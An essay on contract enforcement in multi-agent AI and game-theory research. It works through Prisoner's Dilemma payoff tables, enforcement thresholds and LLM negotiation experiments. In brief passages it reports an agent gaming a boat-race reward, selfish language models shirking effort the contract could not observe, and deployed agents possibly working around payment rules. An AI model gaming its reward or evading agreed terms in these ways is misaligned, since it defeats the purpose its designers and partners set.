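# Contract enforcement as an assumption in multi-agent AI research

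## Contracts, side payments and what enforcement has to do

Multi-agent AI research studies programs, or agents, that act in a shared environment while each pursues its own reward. Much of this research is about getting agents to cooperate, and one way is to let them sign contracts before they act. Under a typical contract, an agent that acts against the common interest loses some of its reward to the others. In most of these models, the program that runs the simulation transfers the reward automatically, so nobody has to catch the offender or collect the reward. Researchers who use such models therefore assume contract enforcement, meaning everything that makes a contract's terms take effect, without examining it.

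Outside a simulation, someone has to enforce contracts. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, describe why this is difficult for software agents that shop, pay and book on people's behalf. The limits on such an agent are written as text, which cannot make it comply. People and companies have a reason to keep their contracts because they may have to pay compensation for a breach. The law does not generally treat an AI agent as a legal person that can be liable for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may be liable. The researchers argue that even if the law did, a legal obligation would not by itself make the agent care about breaking it.

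### A dilemma and a contract that resolves it

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses the version below to introduce contracts between agents that learn by reinforcement learning (RL), or trial and error. (A journal version by Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, followed in 2024.) The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

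| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **First defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other player does. The second player has the same payoffs, so both defect and get −2 each, although they could have had −1 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone.

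Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give a general test for whether a two-player game is a social dilemma. In their test, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, and either T > R (which they call greed) or P > S (fear), or both. Here R = −1, P = −2, T = 0 and S = −3, so greed and fear are both present, with T − R and P − S each equal to 1.

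A side payment is a transfer of reward or money from one agent to another that depends on the agents' actions. Christoffersen and colleagues add a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. When only one player defects, the defector's payoff falls from 0 to −1.5 and the cooperator's rises from −3 to −1.5. When both defect, each pays the other 1.5, so the payments cancel.

| With the contract | Second cooperates | Second defects |
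|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **First defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperation is now the dominant strategy. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields −1 and defecting yields −1.5. Against a defector, cooperating yields −1.5 and defecting yields −2. Any payment above 1 would have had this effect, because defecting used to gain a player 1, and a payment of 1.5 leaves a margin of 0.5. The sum in each cell is unchanged, because the contract only moves reward between the players. The prospect of the payment is what makes cooperation dominant, but no payment takes place when both players cooperate. A run in which everyone cooperates therefore doesn't show whether the payment would have arrived.

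The players still have to agree to the contract. Suppose one proposes it and the other accepts or refuses. Game theorists solve a game with stages by working backwards to find a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy at any point the game could reach. Refusing leads to the first table, where each player gets −2, and accepting leads to the second, where each gets −1, so both prefer to sign. Christoffersen and colleagues prove a theorem that extends this reasoning well beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma.

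### Three meanings of "contract"

Researchers apply the word to at least three different arrangements, and enforcement has a different part in each.

A party that makes a promise says what it will do but remains free to break it. Singh and Chopra (2020), in *Computational Governance and Violable Contracts for Blockchain Applications*, design a formal language for such promises. In one example, a seller commits to ship within five days of payment if the buyer orders and pays at least 90 per cent of the quoted price within ten minutes of the quote. A program reads the recorded events and determines whether the seller kept the commitment. If not, the buyer can hold the seller to account, but the program does not ship the goods or return the money. Singh and Chopra chose this design because they object to smart contracts, programs that execute an agreement automatically on a blockchain (a shared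 ledger that no single party controls) and so take decisions out of the parties' hands. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma only promise to cooperate, their payoffs are still those in the first table, where defection is dominant.

An action commitment leaves an agent no choice but the promised action. Hughes and colleagues built their main contract this way. At every step, each agent may name a partner, an action for that partner and an action of its own in return. When two agents' offers match, the environment blocks all their other actions. Two prisoners who committed to cooperate this way would have only one cell of the table left. The researchers call this method heavy-handed, and they also tried one modelled on contract law, in which an agent that signs loses reward if it doesn't do what it promised within a fixed number of steps. An agent can break this second kind of contract,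 but the reward it loses does not go to the injured partner.

The agreement to pay 1.5 is a reward-transfer contract, an accepted rule that moves reward between agents depending on states and actions but leaves every action available. In economics, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) had studied a similar arrangement in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*. Their players make binding offers to pay one another for particular actions, then choose freely how to play the altered game. Jackson and Wilkie contrast this with earlier work by Kalai and Samet, in which players in effect commit themselves to the actions.

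Christoffersen and colleagues point out that their model has no notion of breaking a contract. A player who defects and pays 1.5 has complied in full, since the contract puts a price on defection but does not forbid it. Breach would mean failing to do or pay what an accepted contract requires, in this case by defecting and keeping the 1.5, and the model does not allow that move. Guaranteed enforcement therefore means that every payment a contract specifies takes place, without error, delay or cost.

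### The four jobs of enforcement

The second table describes the players' real situation only if an enforcer observes what they did, decides whether it was a breach, collects the payment, and stops either player from leaving or rewriting the deal. A simulator does all this in a few lines of code. It stores the actions, compares them with the rule, subtracts 1.5 from one total and adds it to the other, and gives the agents no way to leave or rewrite the deal.

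Observation is harder than the example suggests. A player who cooperates and gets −3 knows that the other defected, but a judge who sees neither payoff has only two conflicting accounts. Economists therefore distinguish what the parties can observe from what is verifiable, meaning what the enforcer can establish. Jackson and Wilkie explicitly assume that offers are public and legally enforceable and that a third party, such as a court, can observe the actions. Where no third party can do so, sensors may help, but they make mistakes. Singh and Chopra imagine a holiday flat whose smoke detector reports a guest for smoking when the guest was only using a deep fryer. A similar error in the Prisoner's Dilemma would charge a cooperator 1.5. If both players had cooperated, the one wrongly charged would end up with −2.5 and the other with 0.5, which is more than either can get in any cell of either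 table. Such errors therefore give the players a reason to make false accusations.

Once the facts are established, someone must decide what they count as under the contract. The Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out this step because its two actions are already labeled "cooperate" and "defect", while real conduct has no such labels. Singh and Chopra describe a nurse who breaks a hospital rule by sharing a patient's data without consent during an emergency, when the patient is unable to give it. They argue that the nurse did break the rule but might still deserve a reward for saving a life. They therefore separate the finding of a violation from the response to it. A program works out from the recorded events that a violation has occurred, and other rules can refer to that finding and determine what follows.

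The example depends most heavily on outside help for collection. Suppose that observation and judgment are both perfect but that the defector hands over the 1.5 voluntarily. This adds a final decision to the game, which can also be analyzed by working backwards. A player who has already defected against a cooperator gets −1.5 by paying and 0 by not paying, so it does not pay. Both players can foresee this when they choose their actions, so the contract changes nothing and they are back in the first table. Something has to take the payment from an unwilling player. A court can do that by force of law. Alternatively, each player can lock up collateral in advance, from which a penalty can be taken. In the example, each player would deposit 1.5 before the game, which is possible only if each has that much. Ciliberto and colleagues rely on a similar device, escrow, in which a neutral system holds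 the client's money until the contractor proves that the work is complete, and returns it if the deadline passes first. If collection is likely but not certain, the players' situation lies somewhere between the two tables.

A player gains nothing by announcing, before anyone moves, that it is withdrawing from the contract. Both players then know that they face the first table, both defect, and the player that withdrew gets −2 when it could have had −1. But a player that withdraws secretly, while its partner still expects the contract to hold, can defect against a cooperator and keep the full payoff of 0. So can a player that defects first and withdraws before making the payment it owes. An enforcer therefore doesn't have to forbid all withdrawal, but it does have to prevent players from withdrawing secretly or after they defect.

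Rewriting a contract raises a similar problem when one side, or an outsider, can impose the change. Changes that both sides accept are ordinary renegotiation. Singh and Chopra cite the DAO, an investment fund that existed as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. An attacker exploited a flaw in the code and took about 50 million US dollars. A large fraction of Ethereum's active participants then agreed to a fork, a switch to a new version of the ledger that reversed the theft. The cause may have been good, but the fork showed that a large enough group of users could alter a record that was supposed to be unalterable.

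Action commitments need a different kind of enforcement. An enforcer that can block a forbidden action beforehand does not need to collect a penalty afterwards, but it must control every means by which the agent could act. Ciliberto and colleagues prefer prevention for agents that handle money and documents because compensation cannot undo every harm.

### Bad outcomes under perfect enforcement

A contract can lead to a poor result even when the enforcer does all four jobs correctly. To find out whether the contract or its enforcement is at fault, one can ask whether the result would still have been poor if every payment the contract specified had been made. If so, the fault is in the contract; otherwise, enforcement failed.

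If the payment in the Prisoner's Dilemma is lowered from 1.5 to 0.5, both players defect. Defecting against a cooperator now yields −0.5, which is better than the −1 from cooperating, and cooperating with a defector yields −2.5, which is worse than the −2 from defecting. The contract is badly chosen, because even with perfect enforcement each player pays the other 0.5 and the payments cancel out.

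Agents may also choose contracts that benefit themselves but lower the joint payoff. Jackson and Wilkie consider two people who can each contribute one unit to a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 2; if neither does, each gets 0; if only one does, the contributor gets −1 and the other 4. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. If one of them contributes nothing and offers the other slightly more than 1 to contribute, the other does marginally better by accepting. The one who made the offer keeps almost 3, more than the 2 from mutual contribution, but their joint payoff drops from 4 to 3. Jackson and Wilkie show that such manoeuvring can produce inefficient outcomes even when contracts are binding, free to write and based on full information, including in some games whose outcome was efficient without contracts.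 They stress that much depends on how the players propose and accept contracts. In the running example, this manoeuvre brings no gain, because a player who defects and pays the other just over 1 to cooperate ends slightly below −1, no better than under mutual cooperation.

A contract can also be incomplete, meaning that it doesn't cover some situations that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars, which looks complete but doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. The contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma is complete only because the game has four outcomes and the contract covers them all. If the players had a third action that harmed the partner as defection does but that the contract didn't cover, they would take it,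 and an enforcer would have nothing to collect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the same fault in the rewards that designers give to AI systems. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing video game with the game's points as its reward, and it learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finish the race.

Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own system, enforcing a contract's clauses cannot repair an agreement that "says the wrong thing". Enforcement also affects what contracts contain. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list its cost among the reasons why contracts are incomplete, since people who draft contracts leave out terms that would need expensive evidence or that no enforcer could verify. A real contract may therefore lack a term because the enforcer is too weak to police it. In a simulation where everything can be observed for free, researchers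 have no such reason to leave terms out, and they can write contracts on conduct that no court or monitoring system could check.

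## Why models guarantee enforcement, and what the guarantee buys

Researchers who simulate contracts took the assumption of free enforcement from game theory and economics. John Nash, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), called a game cooperative when two people can discuss it and agree on a joint plan, which he assumed to be enforceable. His model needs a kind of umpire to hold the players to their agreement and to the threats they made while negotiating it. Game theorists still separate cooperative from non-cooperative games. Cooperative game theory assumes that players can make binding agreements, and studies which groups form and how their members divide the gains. In non-cooperative game theory, players keep a promise only if doing so is in their interest when the time comes. If Nash's umpire enforced their agreements, the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma would agree to cooperate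 and get −1 each.

Ronald Coase made a similar assumption in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), though only for the first part of his argument. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three destroy 6, so at 1 dollar a ton the third steer costs the farmer 3 dollars. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he must pay the farmer 3 dollars to keep the third steer. If he isn't liable, the farmer will pay him up to 3 dollars to get rid of it, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than 3 dollars to him. Coase derived this result by assuming that bargaining costs nothing, then dropped the assumption. He included the inspection needed to make sure that people observe the terms among the costs of real transactions.

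Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) drops the assumption that the enforcer can see what each party did, but keeps the assumption that every payment the contract specifies is made. An employer hires a worker whose effort affects the result. If the employer can see the effort, a forcing contract is enough. It pays the agreed amount for the promised effort and penalizes anything else. If the employer sees only the result, the contract has to reward good results, which exposes the worker to bad luck, and the two lose part of the deal's potential value. Holmström also showed that any further signal that carries information about effort can improve the contract.

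Computer scientists first used contracts to divide work among the machines, or nodes, of a network. In Reid Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), a node with a task announces it, other nodes bid, and the winner does the work and reports back. All the nodes are working on the same problem, so none would gain by cheating and the contracts don't need to be enforced.

In *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (1996), Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser studied self-interested agents. An agent that has accepted a job may later get a better offer, which it would have to turn down under a fully binding contract. Under leveled commitment, either party can leave by paying a penalty set in advance. Sandholm and Lesser showed that this can make both parties better off on average, even though an agent that wants to leave may hold out, hoping the other will leave first and pay.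 An agent can abandon the job, but it must then pay the penalty. The contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma works the same way, since a player may defect but can't keep the 1.5.

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* cites Holmström, Smith, and Sandholm and Lesser as related work. By the time it appeared, commitment had become a research topic in its own right. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) listed it among four capabilities that agents need for cooperation, along with understanding, communication and institutions. Two agents may understand each other perfectly and still fail to cooperate because neither can make a promise that the other has reason to believe. Dafoe and colleagues thought researchers still had to develop the means of making such promises, whereas a model with guaranteed payments assumes those means already exist.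 They also warned that the same means would make threats more credible.

### How the guarantee enters the code

In reinforcement learning, a program called the environment keeps track of the state of the world. At each step it takes in the agents' actions and gives each agent a reward. Write Rᵢ(s, a) for agent i's reward when the state is s and the agents take the actions a. A contract θ adds a transfer θᵢ(s, a), which may be positive or negative, and the transfers to all agents sum to zero. Once the agents have signed, agent i receives

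Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a).

The learning algorithm receives this sum as a single number. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, with no separate record that part of it is a debt. The agent has no action for refusing to pay, so the paper can state that there is "no concept of 'breaking' a contract". The 2022 draft called the mechanism that transfers the reward a "reward transfer API" (an API is an interface through which one program uses another).

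The later versions add little about who would enforce the contracts outside a simulation. The 2023 conference text of *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* lists a discussion of enforcement in its outline for section 7, but that section doesn't include one. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Haupt and colleagues describe the transfers as binding and the agreement as voluntary, but name no enforcer.

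*Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, Christoffersen's 2024 thesis, describes more explicitly what the agents receive. They get "software infrastructure to precommit", and they negotiate a binding change to all their objective functions, the quantities they try to maximize. This is stronger than a debt, because a company that owes money under a contract still wants to keep it, while an agent whose objective has changed has no separate wish to keep the reward it gave up. Developers who control the training of every agent can literally make this change by altering the reward the agents learn from. But for an agent that has already been trained and deployed, a payment rule is another feature of its surroundings, and the agent may look for a way around it.

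### The case for the assumption

One good reason to start with guaranteed payments is that they make failures to cooperate easier to diagnose. When every payment is certain, distrust of the payments can't be why agents fail to cooperate, so researchers can look for other causes. Haupt and colleagues found that exploration, the trial of unfamiliar options during learning, was one such cause, and devised a training method to deal with it. If the payments had also been unreliable, it would have been hard to tell whether an agent that turned down a good contract was learning badly or was right to distrust it.

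The assumption also keeps the mathematics manageable. In a Markov game, the standard model of several agents acting step by step, the current state and actions determine the probability of each next state. Adding θ to the rewards of a Markov game produces another Markov game, so existing theorems and training algorithms still apply. If agents could default, the state would have to include who owes what and what evidence exists. The agents would need new actions, such as paying late or disputing a claim. The model would also have to describe the enforcer, including its errors and perhaps its motives. Each addition can create new equilibria, which makes it harder to prove a result about all of them.

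In some settings the assumption is also roughly true. A company that runs a marketplace and holds every agent's balance can debit one account and credit another, much as a simulator does. The assumption is less accurate where agents have different owners and keep their own funds.

These reasons support a conclusion about what agents would do if payments were certain. That conclusion can be very strong, as the main theorem of the contract papers shows.

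### Why every equilibrium is jointly optimal

The theorem concerns a Markov game with an opening stage in which one agent proposes a contract and each of the others accepts or refuses. If all accept, the contract applies for the whole game; if anyone refuses, they play the original game. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* proves that every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the sum of the agents' original rewards, provided that the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts and everything relevant is observable. The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the argument.

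If any agent refuses a contract, each agent i gets a payoff dᵢ, which is assumed to be the same whichever contract was offered. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect after a refusal, so d₁ = d₂ = −2. No agent will accept a contract that leaves it with less than dᵢ.

The next step uses the plan of action with the highest joint payoff, W*. In the example, both players cooperate under this plan and W* = −2, compared with −4 when both defect. The proposer can secure the plan with a forcing contract like Holmström's, in which any agent that departs from the plan pays the others a penalty larger than the most it could gain by departing, whether immediately or later in the game. A penalty of 1.5 is enough in the example, since defecting gains a player only 1.

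This contract would give each player −1. The second player would get −2 without it, so the proposer can also ask for a signing transfer of 1, a fixed sum that the second player pays for the contract to take effect. With that transfer, the payoffs are as follows.

| With penalty and signing transfer | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 0, −2 | −0.5, −2.5 |
| **First defects** | −0.5, −2.5 | −1, −3 |

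Cooperation is dominant for both players. At a price of exactly 1, the second player gets −2 whether it signs or refuses, but in equilibrium it must sign. If it refused, the first player could ask for 0.99, which would leave the second strictly better off for signing and give the first −0.01, far more than −2. The first player could then do better by asking for 0.999, and so on, so it would have no best offer, which an equilibrium requires.

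The last step is to compare this contract with every alternative. If a contract leads to a joint payoff of W, the other agents must get at least their refusal payoffs, so the proposer gets at most W minus the sum of those payoffs. That sum is fixed, and the proposer keeps whatever the others don't need in order to sign, so it does best by choosing a contract that leads to W*, the largest possible joint payoff.

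Cooperation raises the joint payoff by 2, and by the same reasoning, the first player gets all of that gain in equilibrium. The second player ends with −2, the same as it would get without contracts. In this theorem, "socially optimal" means the highest total payoff, regardless of how fairly it is divided.

The proof depends on each assumption. If the set of contracts left out the right penalty or signing transfer, the proposer might settle for a plan with lower total welfare. If the contract could not depend on who defected, nothing would trigger the penalty. Haupt and colleagues extend the analysis to limited sets of contracts and to games in which agents see only part of the state. They show that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare in these settings, though not necessarily to the maximum.

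The proof uses guaranteed payment twice, once to make the penalty a deterrent and once to make the signing transfer worth offering. It also requires large penalties. A second player that defected against a cooperator would owe 1 for signing and 1.5 for defecting, a total of 2.5. In a long game, a single breach of the contract may bring gains over many later steps, so the penalty may have to be many times the reward at any one step. Large penalties are not a problem in a simulation, where an agent's total can fall below zero and no agent incurs the penalty in equilibrium. Outside a simulation, a larger penalty deters defection more strongly but also gives an agent that owes it more to gain by not paying.

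### When more than one agent can make offers

The result also depends on who may propose contracts. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* includes an example in which it fails once several agents can propose, even though the payments remain certain. This can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example. Suppose both players propose contracts simultaneously, and a contract takes effect only if the proposals match. The first player proposes the contract above, which would give it 0 and the other −2. The second proposes the same contract with the roles reversed. Since the proposals differ, there is no contract, and both players defect and get −2. A player who switched to the other's contract would also get −2, so failing to agree is an equilibrium, and the players lose everything they could have gained from a contract.

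*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms: Side Payments Among Players* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) goes further by removing the need for acceptance. Each player announces what it will pay the others for each combination of actions. Each announcement binds the player who makes it, and nobody can veto it. In the public-good example, this lets one player get almost 3 by paying the other just over 1 to contribute alone.

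With two players, neither can prevent the other from doing this. Suppose the second player has promised the first payments to steer it towards contributing. The first can cancel these by promising to pay the same amounts back for the same actions, and then add its own offer of just over 1. Each player can therefore secure almost 3 against any definite offer from the other, but they have at most 4 to share between them. So no pair of definite offers is stable, including any pair that would lead both to contribute. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have this problem, because the same manoeuvre brings no gain there.

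A single proposer facing a veto would get a better result in the public-good game too. Without a contract, neither player contributes and both get 0. The proposer could offer a contract under which both contribute and the other player pays 2 for signing. The other player would end with 0, no worse than if it refused, and the proposer would get the whole joint payoff of 4. The proposer would choose this efficient plan because paying the other player to contribute alone would earn it only 3. Both procedures guarantee payments, but only this one gives a player a reason to seek the highest total. The reward-transfer theorem therefore depends on the bargaining procedure as much as on enforcement.

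### When the contract cannot distinguish the cases

The discussion so far has assumed that a contract can depend on whatever matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that real contracts cannot, and that people manage with incomplete contracts because institutions outside the contract help fill the gaps. Courts read unstated terms into an agreement, and shared customs tell the parties what they may reasonably expect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems would need some ability to connect their instructions with this surrounding structure, much as people do, but a simulator that only carries out the written formula does not provide that structure.

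Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, prove a theorem about incompleteness. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce good joint outcomes. The researchers divide the possible states of the world into cells. A mechanism can identify the cell that contains the true state, but it must apply the same rule to every state in that cell. They call a cell incontractible if no single combination of actions is best for the group in every state in the cell.

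Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's contract for peas can be adapted to show the difficulty. Suppose that this week a delivery would cost the farmer 200 dollars more than it brings in. In an ordinary week the buyer loses 50 dollars if the peas don't come, but if there is a wedding the loss is 1,000. Delivery is worthwhile for the two of them together only if there is a wedding. The farmer knows whether there is one, but the court can't establish it, so the contract must set one penalty for both cases. With a penalty below 200 a selfish farmer never delivers, and with a penalty above 200 he always does. Each rule gives the wrong result in one of the two cases, even though the court collects every penalty in full. (A penalty of exactly 200 would leave the farmer indifferent, so he might happen to choose correctly, but nothing would make him.)

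To state the theorem, write W*(ω) for the highest joint payoff in state ω. Write W̄(M, ω) for the joint payoff in the best equilibrium that self-interested agents can reach under mechanism M. The cooperation gap is the expected difference between them:

Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W̄(M, ω)].

Huang and colleagues prove that Δ(M) is greater than zero for every available mechanism. They assume strict incontractibility, which means that under each mechanism there is a positive probability of a state in which no jointly best combination of actions is an equilibrium. The difference is positive in those states and can't be negative in any other, so its average is positive. Because the model has finitely many states and actions, there is also some minimum loss that no mechanism can get below.

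The assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the result's importance depends on how often the property holds. Huang and colleagues argue that it is pervasive, because many relevant facts are unpredictable or too expensive to establish. They say it fails where contracts can cover everything, and where unlimited transfers can be made conditional on the right outcome. Those settings are close to the conditions of the reward-transfer theorem, which relies on full observation and large penalties. The two theorems are therefore compatible, and which one applies to a given deployment depends mainly on what the enforcer can observe.

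Their remedy is to change the agents. A prosocial agent maximizes uᵢ + λW, where uᵢ is its own payoff, W is the joint payoff, and λ is the weight it puts on the joint payoff. With no penalty, delivery before a wedding costs the farmer 200 dollars and adds 800 dollars to the joint payoff, so he delivers if λ is above 0.25. In an ordinary week, delivery lowers both his own payoff and the joint payoff, so he stays at home whatever his λ. He acts correctly in both cases because he uses information that the contract could not use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any λ above 1 makes cooperation dominant without a contract.

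Huang and colleagues tested these ideas on five language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. One set of experiments used short scenarios based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and on the Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation is best for both players but risky for a player who cooperates alone. To make the contracts incomplete, the researchers split each action into a high-effort and a low-effort version and let contracts depend only on whether a player cooperated. In some runs the models had no contract. In others they negotiated one, knowing that nobody would enforce it. In the rest, a separate AI program translated the agreement into Python code that enforced it. The prompt told some models to maximize their own payoff and others to maximize the group's. These were the averages for the Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden effort, on a scale where 100 is best for the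 group:

| Instruction to the model | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Neither instruction | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximize group payoff | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Enforcement helped the selfish models, but they remained far from the best outcome. They cooperated in 82 per cent of cases under enforced contracts, but then put in less of the effort that was hidden from the contract. In the Stag Hunt they cooperated in 98 per cent of cases and scored only 32. Without the hidden effort, the shortfall under enforced contracts dropped to 16 points in both games, which could not be distinguished from chance. The losses were smaller in payoffs than the scores suggest, since selfish models under enforced contracts still earned 63 per cent of what prosocial models earned without a contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma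 and 87 per cent in the Stag Hunt.

The near-perfect scores in the bottom row are weaker evidence than they look, because the prompt told those models to pursue roughly what the researchers then measured. The scores mainly show that the models followed the instruction. The experiment is also closer to Holmström's problem of hidden effort than to the farmer's problem. Its contract could not take account of something a player did, whereas the theorem concerns contracts that cannot take account of the state of the world. Holmström proposed using other signals of effort, such as the result, but the experiment's contract had no access to any.

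The second set of experiments comes closer to the theorem. Groups of models fished from a shared pond each month, and the fish grew back at a rate that was either fixed and known or random. When the rate was fixed, a contract could in principle state the ideal catch, and the code could hold every agent to it. But the enforced contracts reduced the group's total gain by about 28 units compared with no contract, while unenforced contracts raised it by about 32. Under enforcement, the selfish models wrote catch limits well below what the pond could sustain, and when a limit was provably wasteful, they renegotiated it in only 12.2 per cent of rounds. The fish lasted longer under the enforced limits, 8.3 months on average compared with 6.2 without a contract, but the catch was smaller. The code enforced poor contracts as written, unless translating them into code introduced mistakes, which the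 researchers did not measure.

Prosocial instructions had a much larger effect. Averaged over all the contract conditions, total gain was about 120 units higher in the most prosocial of six group settings than in the least. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one selfish agent can ruin a prosocial group and come out ahead of the others, so this remedy has an enforcement problem too. They suggest that agents might inspect one another's code before cooperating. Someone would then have to verify an agent's values, rather than its conduct as under a contract.

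Economists have considered a milder version of the same remedy for people. In *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, Frydlinger and Hart start from the view that long-term contracts for complex transactions are inevitably incomplete. They propose writing widely shared norms, such as fairness and integrity, into the contract as guiding principles. They argue that most people are already inclined to follow such norms, and that putting them in the contract can strengthen the inclination.

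It is less clear whether language models have a similar inclination. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from the models' choices in the simple games, with no contract and no instruction about whose payoff to pursue. It was at or near zero for four of the five models, which makes them selfish by this measure, and 4.1 or more for GPT-4o. Yet in the hidden-effort Prisoner's Dilemma, models with no such instruction went from 9.2 without a contract to 88.7 with one they knew nobody would enforce, and enforcement added nothing further. The prompts had suggested fines, transfers and third-party enforcement as things to negotiate about, which may have nudged the models towards cooperation. Even so, the low estimates of λ come from games without contracts, so they are a poor guide to how the same models behave once they have made an agreement.

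## When weak enforcement changes what agents do in a single deal

A real court or monitoring system catches some breaches, misses others and occasionally penalizes the wrong party. The effect of these errors is easiest to see in a single deal between parties who will never meet again, because neither can punish the other later.

### A threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose a defector again owes the other player a fine t, but the enforcer now collects it only with probability p. With probability q, the enforcer wrongly fines a cooperator. Each player has deposited collateral b, and the enforcer can take no more than that, so it collects min(t, b), the smaller of the two. The players are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff.

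Defecting still gains a player 1, whatever the other does. It also raises the player's expected fine from q × min(t, b) to p × min(t, b). The fines a player receives depend only on what the other does, so they don't affect the choice. Cooperation is therefore dominant when

(p − q) × min(t, b) > 1.

With a fine of 1.5, enough collateral and no wrongful fines, p must exceed 2/3. These are the average payoffs when p is 0.6:

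| Fine of 1.5, collected 60 per cent of the time | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −1 | −2.1, −0.9 |
| **First defects** | −0.9, −2.1 | −2, −2 |

When p is 0.6, defecting is better by 0.1 whatever the other player does. Both players defect, their expected fines cancel, and each gets −2, as if they had never signed. If p rises to 0.7, defecting against a cooperator yields −1.05, which is worse than the −1 from cooperating, so both cooperate. Raising p from 0 to 0.6, or from 0.7 to 1, therefore doesn't change what either player does. A researcher who made payments fail 10 per cent of the time and saw no drop in cooperation would learn only that 90 per cent is above the threshold for cooperation.

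Wrongful fines weaken the contract as much as missed ones do. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) credit this point to Ivan Png in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement. Wrongful fines reduce the difference between what a player expects to pay for defecting and for cooperating. If an enforcer catches 90 per cent of defectors but also fines 25 per cent of cooperators, p − q is 0.65 and the left side of the condition is 0.975. Both players defect, although p is far above 2/3.

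The larger the fine, the more often collection can fail before the contract stops working. With q = 0 and enough collateral, a fine of t still works if collection fails less than 1 − 1/t of the time, which is a third for a fine of 1.5 and three quarters for a fine of 4. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026), a mathematical note on an app that coordinates travellers, sets the charge for departing from an agreement at exactly what the traveller would save by departing, which leaves no margin for failed collection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that charge would be 1, so a player certain to pay it would be indifferent between defecting and cooperating, and any chance of escaping it would make defection better. The note does list what the charge requires, including the authority to impose it and no cap below the required amount.

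### When the good outcome is already an equilibrium

The threshold is so sharp because cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends entirely on the fine. Suppose instead that two hunters are in a Stag Hunt, where they get 4 each if both go after a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium even without a fine, since a hunter who switched to the hare would lose 1. Hunting hares separately is also an equilibrium, and a hunter who doesn't trust the other to go after the stag will choose the hare.

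If a hunter thinks the other will go after the stag with probability x, the stag is worth 4x and the hare 3, so x must exceed 75 per cent. Now add a contract under which anyone who hunts a hare owes the other t, collected with probability p. The hunter then chooses the stag if

x > (3 − pt) / 4.

A fine of 2 that is paid half the time lowers how confident each hunter must be that the other will hunt the stag from 75 to 50 per cent. An even weaker fine would still help a little, and once both hunters expect each other to hunt the stag, neither has a reason to breach. Cooperation under unreliable payments in a Stag Hunt is therefore poor evidence that the same payments would work in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

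With more players, a contract that solves a dilemma under full enforcement can leave a coordination problem under weak enforcement. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) analyzes a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players promise in advance to pay if they defect. In its example, universal cooperation is an equilibrium exactly when every promised payment exceeds 1. For it to be the only equilibrium, one player's promise must also exceed another's by more than 1. Promises of 2, 2 and 3.2 meet both conditions. But if only 70 per cent of payments arrive, those promises are worth 1.4, 1.4 and 2.24 on average. Universal cooperation is still an equilibrium, but the largest difference between promises is now 0.84, so universal defection is an equilibrium too.

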